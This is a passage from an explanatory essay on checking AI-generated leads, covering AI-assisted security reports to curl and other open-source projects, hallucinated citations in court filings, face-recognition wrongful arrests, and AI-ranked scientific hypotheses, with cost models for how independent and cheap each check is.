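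curl added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports. It banned offenders, who could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project closed the bounty and moved its security reports to GitHub. That move was a mistake, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), and on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, the platform it had used before, still without rewards.

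By April the junk reports had almost disappeared. In a post collected under *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, and that reports were arriving roughly twice as fast as in 2025.

Stenberg's first figures, in early February, suggested that ending the bounty had made little difference. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him that they were seeing the same trend. Better models are probably the larger cause of the improvement. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects and found a similar improvement. Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share they judged valid rose by about five percentage points per quarter. The share without a clear verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so some of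 the weaker reports may still be awaiting one.

### Better reports, more work

When 5% of reports are real, the curl team reads an average of 20 for each vulnerability it confirms. At 15%, it reads fewer than seven, but its total work can still go up if enough additional reports arrive.

Suppose a report takes two hours to assess, and a real vulnerability takes another ten hours to repair and announce. If a team receives 100 reports and 5% are real, it spends 200 hours on assessment and 50 on repairs and announcements, for a total of 250. If it receives 200 reports and 15% are real, it spends 400 hours on assessment and 300 on repairs and announcements, for a total of 700. Even if a perfect filter removed the 170 false reports, the remaining 30 would take 360 hours, more than all 100 reports in the first case.

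curl's own record shows the same shift from rejecting reports to repairing code. The project published nine vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Stenberg (2026), in *My first 20,000 curl commits*. In 2026 it had confirmed 81 before the year was over. Many other reports pointed to ordinary bugs, which also need fixing. In October Stenberg wrote that the main maintainers all felt overloaded, although the reports were now "typically accurate and correct".

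### Four scans of the same code

curl has also received batches of findings from people who scanned its whole codebase with AI. In 2025 the team worked through 809 possible issues from two tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% led to fixes, as Stenberg (2025) reported that October.

In May 2026, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected partners, ran it on curl for the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned. A month later, an engineer from Trail of Bits reported 22 issues, presumably found with OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, one was a vulnerability and the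 rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

The largest recent batch came on 5 November from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that curl had asked to join. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities, five were real, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report misidentified correct curl code as a flaw and proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

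| Scan | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and Aisle, 2025 | 809 | not given | about 15% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 | most |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 41 |

The email called the November scan's findings vulnerabilities, but only 11% of them were, while 91% were problems in the code. A maintainer will therefore seldom waste her time if she treats each finding as a lead to something odd at a particular place in the code, but she will usually be wrong if she issues security warnings based on the labels.

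The table can't be used to rank the tools, because earlier scans and hundreds of repairs had already removed the easier bugs from the code each tool searched, and curl was one of the most heavily audited C programs to begin with. The team had also raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability by November, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Maintainers also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, recounts that one Friday in April he confirmed a vulnerability and then decided that it was just a bug.

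Precision also counts every finding equally, regardless of severity. In September, an Anthropic employee using the same OSS Scanner had reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. It was only the third curl vulnerability since 2021 that the project had rated high severity. One such report could justify reading many trivial ones, though Stenberg wrote after the November batch that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed that minor.

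### A noisy lead in the Linux kernel

How many false reports are worth sorting through depends on what the person checking them hopes to find. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan describes testing this in 2025 with o3, then a new OpenAI model. He started from a vulnerability he had already found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave o3 the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand it and asked 100 times for bugs of that type.

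The model found the vulnerability in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false positives. He does not explain why these numbers add up to 102, but the discrepancy hardly changes the result. The model, o3, produced about three and a half false reports for every correct one.

Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. It found the known vulnerability only once, but its other reports included a similar vulnerability that he had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. Rejecting fifty false reports at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours, which is not long for finding a remotely exploitable flaw in the Linux kernel.

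Heelan also realized from reading the new report that his own fix for the first vulnerability was inadequate. He had planned to clear a pointer after the program freed the memory it pointed to, but a second connection could still use the pointer before it was cleared. When a commenter objected that language models don't understand code, he replied that it would not matter if 99% of the output were nonsense, as long as there was a way to verify the results.

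That depends on who has to verify the reports. Heelan knew this code well, chose when to run the experiment and sorted out the false reports himself. If he had sent every report to the kernel's developers, the model's precision would have been the same, but the developers would have spent the eight hours instead of him.

### Who pays for the check

In the cost model, the developer who asks the question also checks the answer, so she has a reason to stop when checking takes too much effort. Someone who sends an AI report to a stranger doesn't have that reason. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called this an "asymmetric cost" in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), because prompting a model to find a "problem" takes little effort, while responding to the report is slow and takes a lot of work.

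A bounty makes this worse. Suppose it takes five minutes to generate and send a report that has a 1% chance of being right. At curl's lowest reward of $500, each report is worth $5 on average to the sender, or $60 an hour. If the team needs two hours to reject each wrong report, it spends about 200 hours on them for every real vulnerability. Before AI, a sender had to put in hours or days of work, which a 1% chance of $500 didn't justify.

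curl's notice about the end of the bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed incentives to "make up" problems in bad faith. But bad faith isn't necessary. Stenberg thinks many senders honestly believe that if they ask ChatGPT for a security flaw, it will find one. Money isn't necessary either, since reports kept coming after the rewards stopped, and the finder of a vulnerability still gets public credit.

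The flood is hard to see among ordinary bug reports, which offer less credit and no reward. Liu and colleagues found that the total number of bug reports in their 101 projects stayed fairly stable, even as the share involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Stenberg wrote at the end of 2025 that the junk filling curl's security inbox had not reached its public bug tracker.

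Maintainers can avoid the work of checking reports by not answering them. Liu and colleagues distinguish reports of bugs that AI discovered from reports in which AI helped describe a bug that a person had run into. Fewer than 20% of the AI-discovered reports received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Of the 160 that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Some of these bugs were surely real, so ignoring the reports saves maintainers time but loses good leads along with bad ones.

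### Reproducing a bug before reporting it

Senders can do much of the checking themselves by running a test case for each suspected bug and dropping any that does not reproduce. Mozilla's early audits, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced too many false positives to use widely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the improvement to software that lets a model write and run test cases and discard suspected bugs that do not reproduce. PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 bugs attributed to Claude Mythos Preview in a single Firefox release.

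A count of repairs doesn't show what share of reports were correct. Liu and colleagues give that share for their own reports of 53 bugs, which AI had found by fuzzing programs with random data. Before sending any reports, they cut each failing input down to the minimum and ran it on the latest version. Other team members checked that the test had called the library in a permitted way. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the 53 bugs and rejected two, and most of the rest had no verdict yet. The 95% confirmation rate among decided reports is impressive, but fuzzing starts from an actual failure, so the method of discovery explains part of that rate.

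A reproducer from a model also needs checking. In the wider dataset, maintainers rejected 24% of openly AI-generated reproducers (8 of 34), compared with 5% of the others. But reports where AI helped reproduce the bug were more likely to be valid than similar reports without that help. AI help with writing the report made no measurable difference to validity.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents try to disprove each suspected bug before anyone reports it. Over 31 days, the agents eliminated about 135 of 171 candidates. But all ten agents assigned to review a suspected flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL confirmed it, even though it did not exist. Another agent refuted it by compiling the library and running a test. Reviewers also unanimously rejected a bug in an image-colour library. A person then revived it, and it became a published vulnerability.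 Agarwal concluded that every security finding needs a test before disclosure, however many models agree.

The largest set of independent checks covers vulnerabilities reported by Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) reports that the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms, which reproduce each issue, had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, cites a similar result, in which a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from the commercial agent Aikido Attack.

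These rates are better compared with the 91% of OSS Scanner's findings that pointed to some real problem in curl than with curl's 11%, because the firms were answering a different question. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. Precision is lower when the severity rating must also be correct. Of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that severe, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. The firms also took the most serious candidates first, so the 31,590 they had not reviewed may be less reliable.

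Even with checks of this quality, reports arrive faster than repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. Although the share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, the number without one tripled to about 4,460. Anthropic misses some patches that projects release without an announcement, and repairs always lag behind reports. Still, the company said in May that its disclosures were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", as SecurityWeek reported.

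### When people stop reading the warnings

Programmers had this problem before language models, with static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* and found that they generally thought the tools were useful, but that false positives and badly presented warnings discouraged their use.

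*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's rule that no more than about 10% of the warnings shown during code review may be "effective false positives", which are warnings the developer decides not to act on, even if they are technically correct. With 4 wrong findings in 45, or 9%, OSS Scanner would just meet that limit. But 11 of the bugs it found in curl were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. If the team never fixes them, 15 of the 45 findings, or 33%, would be effective false positives.

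A 10% limit on noise suits a case like Google's, where thousands of developers see warnings every day, mostly about minor faults. The same limit would have ruled out Heelan's experiment, which was worthwhile at 98% noise because one person read the output once, looking for something valuable. A volunteer who receives a stream of low-severity reports is closer to Google's case.

High precision may not be enough if the lead is hard to use. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) tested a tool that compares passing and failing test runs and ranks a program's lines by how likely each is to contain the fault. They gave 34 graduate students two programs to debug. Only the stronger programmers were faster with the tool, and only on the easier program. Moving the faulty line up or down the list made no significant difference. The students did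 not work down the list in order, and they often could not see what was wrong with the faulty line just by looking at it.

Those tools gave a location without an explanation. AI reports tend to have the opposite fault, giving hundreds of lines of repetitive explanation. In advice collected under *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg asks reporters to open with a few sentences of their own describing the problem and the harm it does. If they can't do that, they don't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also asks for a reproducer, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one.

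### What projects have tried

Ignoring AI reports would save the most time, but Stenberg rejects this because users would stay exposed to real vulnerabilities. Charging for reports would make senders more careful. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a $10 fee per report and a $20 payment for each real one. A sender would then need to be right half the time to break even, about three times the rate at which curl confirms reports. The fee would stop the junk but also deter most people who find real flaws.

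curl tried refusing all vulnerability reports for July 2026. In Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and the posts collected with it, he describes immediate relief among the maintainers, who went back to features and neglected code. One report arrived by private email, and he ignored it. The pause helped the people, but it could not make the code safer, and he expected a backlog of reports in August. The first release after the pause fixed nine vulnerabilities. The second, which the project brought forward by two weeks because of the serious flaw reported in September, fixed 22.

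Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on its public bug tracker. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so outsiders can now help with most of the work. Stenberg concedes that each report still takes as much work as before, and that attackers may learn of some flaws slightly earlier. The project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, but it can't dismiss every low-severity flaw, because a reporter can appeal and have another body in the international vulnerability numbering system register it.

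*Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, ran its own scans of 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August 2026. Beforehand, 75 project committees had written down what their software trusts by design, what they leave to whoever runs it and what they consider out of scope. With this guidance, a scan cost about a fifth less, and maintainers could discard findings that fell outside it. Such guidance could have prevented false positives like the three for curl, where Claude Mythos Preview reported documented behaviour. The foundation says false positives were low but gives no rate. Outsiders can still send their own reports, but a project that has already scanned its code can recognise duplicates more quickly.

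Maintainers are also starting to use AI to assess the reports they receive. In Liu and colleagues' data, the share of maintainers' replies that involved AI grew from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026. This should work best where a model runs the reproducer and records the result. A model that only reads the report may accept it as readily as Agarwal's ten reviewers accepted the flaw in OpenSSL.

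Another remedy is to pay the people who do the checking. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies to help maintainers assess and fix what AI finds, according to the Atlantic Council. Split evenly among the 680 projects to which Anthropic alone has reported vulnerabilities, the money would come to about $18,000 each.

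## Does the practice work outside software?

How well the practice works outside software depends on how much time and money it takes to check a lead, and on whether the check is independent of the lead. When a model reports a crash, a maintainer can run the reproducer and watch what the program does. Lawyers, detectives and laboratory scientists also get leads from AI, but they check them against very different evidence. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute. A detective may have no direct way to learn who appears in a blurred video, and a biologist may wait months for an experiment.

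### Looking up a case

A brief, the written argument a lawyer files with a court, cites earlier decisions to support its points, usually with details of where to find them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for looking up these decisions. One uses a citation to find the case on CourtListener, a public database of American court records. Another compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find. A flagged case may still be real, since no database is complete. But court records are safer to check against than a package registry, because a stranger can't make an invented case real by uploading it.

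Courts still find invented cases in filings. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of these decisions had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when Robert's article appeared, on pace for about 200. The latest figures could rise as he finds more decisions. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. He does not consider hallucinations a major problem and thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

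Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so its count isn't an error rate and can't settle the question. The database leaves out invented cases that a lawyer looked up and deleted before filing, as well as those that nobody noticed. In nearly every entry, the person who filed the document missed an error that somebody else later caught.

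### Checks that went back to the model

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the citations after they were questioned.

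Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a more understandable mistake by a lawyer for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer said she had believed her AI tool was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and checked its own citations there. The tool didn't check them, and nonexistent cases appeared in eight court filings. She would have learned this by giving the tool one invented citation, much as Reichenbach's engineer tried a vacuum tube he already knew.

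Adding people doesn't help if none of them looks up the citations in a legal database. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) ruled that five lawyers for the company Lexos broke the rule on signing court papers by signing filings that included "fabricated and misrepresented legal authority". The court fined the lawyer who took responsibility for the ChatGPT citations $5,000 and revoked his admission to the court, and fined two of the others $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

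English prosecutors had a similar failure. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) recounts a High Court judgment about a boy accused of an offence at the age of 11. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and cited a nonexistent case three times in her written record. A more senior colleague confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers found the error after the prosecutors disclosed the record in October. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service had cited a fictitious authority to the court before.

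Even people who have been publicly embarrassed by fake citations may still not check the next ones. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) describes how lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief after opponents caught them citing fake cases, and the new brief contained more of them.

People without lawyers have less practice in checking and often have more at stake. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts of using AI for legal problems. A minority of the writers verified the advice by comparing several models, which is a weak check because models share many of their errors. Some asked other Reddit users about the advice before acting. Most accounts don't mention verification, though some of those writers may have checked without saying so.

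### A real case cited for the wrong point

Looking up a case establishes that it exists, but Hicks writes that only a careful read will show whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A real and relevant case may also no longer be good law because a later court overturned it. A *citator*, a service that tracks how later decisions treated a case, shows this. No lookup shows that a brief concedes a point the client didn't need to give up. To catch that, Hicks recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

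In a Delaware dispute, a lawyer repaired his citations without reading the cases. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge's order, describes the events. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out invented quotations and legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using generative AI to revise the text without verifying the citations. He filed a corrected version, and later insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments.

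Will wrote that the correction had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that fiduciaries, people who must act in another's interest, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle, so checking only that the case exists would not have caught the error.

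The lawyer had blamed a paralegal's review. Will replied that lawyers can't delegate their duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so lack of knowledge about AI is an unlikely explanation. In November Will ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

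Some courts' rules now cover both questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites research that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal tools, which search real legal documents before answering. Those tools are now old, but searching real documents still doesn't ensure that a real case is summarized correctly, although it makes invented cases rarer.

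### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. His reasons are that models can't distinguish true statements from false ones, that users can't see how a model reached a statement, and that lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court. In a shorter piece, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and adds that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers come to trust AI more.

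The best reply is that lawyers have to check anyway. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, notes that they already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify. A practising lawyer objected in the comments that you can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, which he said never happens with a citation from a textbook. He added that verification is as much about finding what the AI left out as checking what it included.

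The objection about nonexistent cases has lost most of its force because a lookup can now flag them quickly, but the objection about omissions still holds. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to find the relevant cases by hand and two hours to read them. If a model finds them in ten minutes, the work takes her two hours and ten minutes instead of five hours. Reading the cases doesn't reduce the saving, because she would have read them anyway. But if she also has to be sure that no decision goes against her client, she may have to do the three-hour search herself, in which case using AI has added ten minutes. The developer who wanted to know that nothing else called `legacy_refund` had a similar problem. Yuvaraj's paradox therefore applies to claims that nothing is missing, and much less to claims that a particular case supports a particular point.

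Trials have found that AI saves time on legal work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were consistently much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* repeated the experiment with a legal research tool and with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Both significantly improved the quality of the work and appeared to keep the gain in speed. These results count against the strongest form of Yuvaraj's claim, though students in an experiment don't risk a fine for citing an invented case and may check less than a lawyer should.

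### A face match as an investigative lead

Police have used the term "lead" for longer than most programmers have. Face recognition software compares a picture, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database of driving-licence or arrest photos and returns the most similar faces. Many American police departments classify a match as an investigative lead and forbid officers to make an arrest on the match alone.

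In 2018 a man stole watches from a Detroit shop, and Michigan State Police software matched a frame of the security video to Robert Williams's old licence photo. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the document sent to Detroit police stated in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not probable cause for arrest. Detroit police then showed a security contractor a line-up of six photos that included Williams's. She had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams, who was not the thief, in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

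Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold such a line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

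The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 police departments that had kept detailed records. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after an AI match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The newspaper counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. Basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would have cleared most of those people before they were arrested.

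New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face recognition match and a photo line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described and his phone showed that he had been miles away. In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps because police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used face recognition to connect her with a bank fraud there. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

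None of this gives an error rate, because few departments publish how many searches they run or how the cases end. Precision may be very low. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said in 2020 that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. A lead that is right 4% of the time can still be worth having if the detective can rule out wrong people easily and without harming them, but an arrest is neither an easy nor a harmless way to do that.

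### Why a line-up doesn't check the match

Detroit police did follow up on the match, and the contractor's choice looked like confirmation. But the software had searched a huge collection of photos for a face like the one in the video, so even a wrong match was likely to look like the thief. Officers choose the other five photos in a line-up to fit only a general description, such as age, build and hair. A witness who picks the face closest to her memory will therefore tend to pick the man the software found, whether or not he is guilty.

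Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 matches are right and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If police found the innocent suspects in a way unrelated to their looks, witnesses might pick 10% of them. They would then identify 35 guilty people and 5 innocent ones, so 88% of the identifications would be right. If the innocent suspects were lookalikes whom witnesses picked 60% of the time, witnesses would identify 35 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Only 54% of the identifications would be right, hardly better than the 50% before anyone saw a photo.

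In general, a check multiplies the odds that a lead is right by

(chance that a right lead passes) / (chance that a wrong lead passes).

The ratio is 7 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. The witness is equally good in both, but the ratios differ because the police came to suspect the people in the photos in different ways.

A check is independent of a lead if whatever made the lead wrong doesn't also make it more likely to pass the check. A line-up is not an independent check on a face match, because an innocent person who looks like the culprit can be matched by the software and then picked by a witness for the same reason. In Robert Williams's case the check was even less independent, because the contractor was judging from the same video as the software. Trevis Williams's height would have been an independent check, since the software compared only faces. So would phone records,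 fingerprints or a receipt from another town, because looking like a thief doesn't affect where a person was.

The tests that a model writes for its own code have the same weakness.

### Hypotheses that take months to test

A well-run experiment is about as independent as a check can be, since the plausibility of an idea doesn't affect how cells in a dish behave. But an experiment may take a laboratory months, while a model can generate fifty ideas in an afternoon, so the order in which scientists test them matters a great deal.

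Suppose 5 of 50 hypotheses are right, and they are tested one at a time, taking two months each. In random order, the first success comes on average at test number (50 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 8.5, after 17 months. If a ranking puts three of the five right hypotheses somewhere in the top ten, the average falls to (10 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 2.75 tests, or five and a half months. The ranking saves almost a year even though seven of its top ten hypotheses are wrong.

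Google's AI co-scientist is a system of several cooperating models that generate hypotheses and rank them by comparing them in pairs. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for liver scarring. It proposed three groups of proteins as drug targets. The researchers tested drugs against all three on small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue, and drugs against two of them reduced the scarring. Gary Peltz, who leads the laboratory, had picked two other targets, and neither worked. These results are encouraging, but five targets are far too few to show that the system chooses better than he does. Success in lab-grown tissue also doesn't mean that a drug will help patients.

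Another test avoided the wait by using a finished experiment. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and had not yet published the answer. They gave the co-scientist the question. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched their result. New Scientist later reported that a 2023 paper from the team contained an important part of the answer, so the system had less to discover than it first seemed.

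Independence also depends on the choice of data. If a model searches a dataset for patterns and proposes the strongest one, that pattern will fit the dataset whether or not it is real, just as a face match will resemble the face in the video. Testing the hypothesis on the same data repeats the mistake made in the line-up. The scientist needs to test it on new data, or on a portion she kept from the model.

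Some claims in an AI research report are much quicker to check than its hypotheses. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists assess statements from reports by their system, which reads papers and analyses data for hours at a time. The scientists judged 79% of the statements accurate overall, 86% of those about the data analysis, which they could rerun, and 58% of those that interpreted the findings. As with legal citations, the claims that were easiest to check were also right more often.

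### The same features in code

| Claim | Ground truth | Time to check | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This line sets the timeout | Source code, running program | Minutes | High |
| This case exists | Court records | About a minute | High |
| This case supports the point | Text of the decision | Minutes to hours | High, if a person reads it |
| No decision goes against the client | A full search | Hours | Low, if the same model searches |
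| This man is the thief | Alibi, phone records, fingerprints | Hours to weeks | High for these, low for a line-up |
| This drug will reduce scarring | Experiment | Months or longer | High with new data |

Looking up a citation compares well with any check on code in speed and cost. Invented cases reached the courts because people didn't check a free record, which would have taken a minute, or because they asked the model again. The false propositions in Delaware took more work to catch, but the decisions were available to read.

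In most of the documented wrongful arrests, as with the invented citations, the lead could have been checked. The Fargo police could have asked for the bank records before the arrest, and New York police already had the victim's description. But some crimes leave no evidence except a poor video. A detective who has only a match then has nothing to check it against and has to leave the lead open. Scientists are in the same position with every new hypothesis until somebody runs the experiment, but usually nobody is jailed while they wait for the result.
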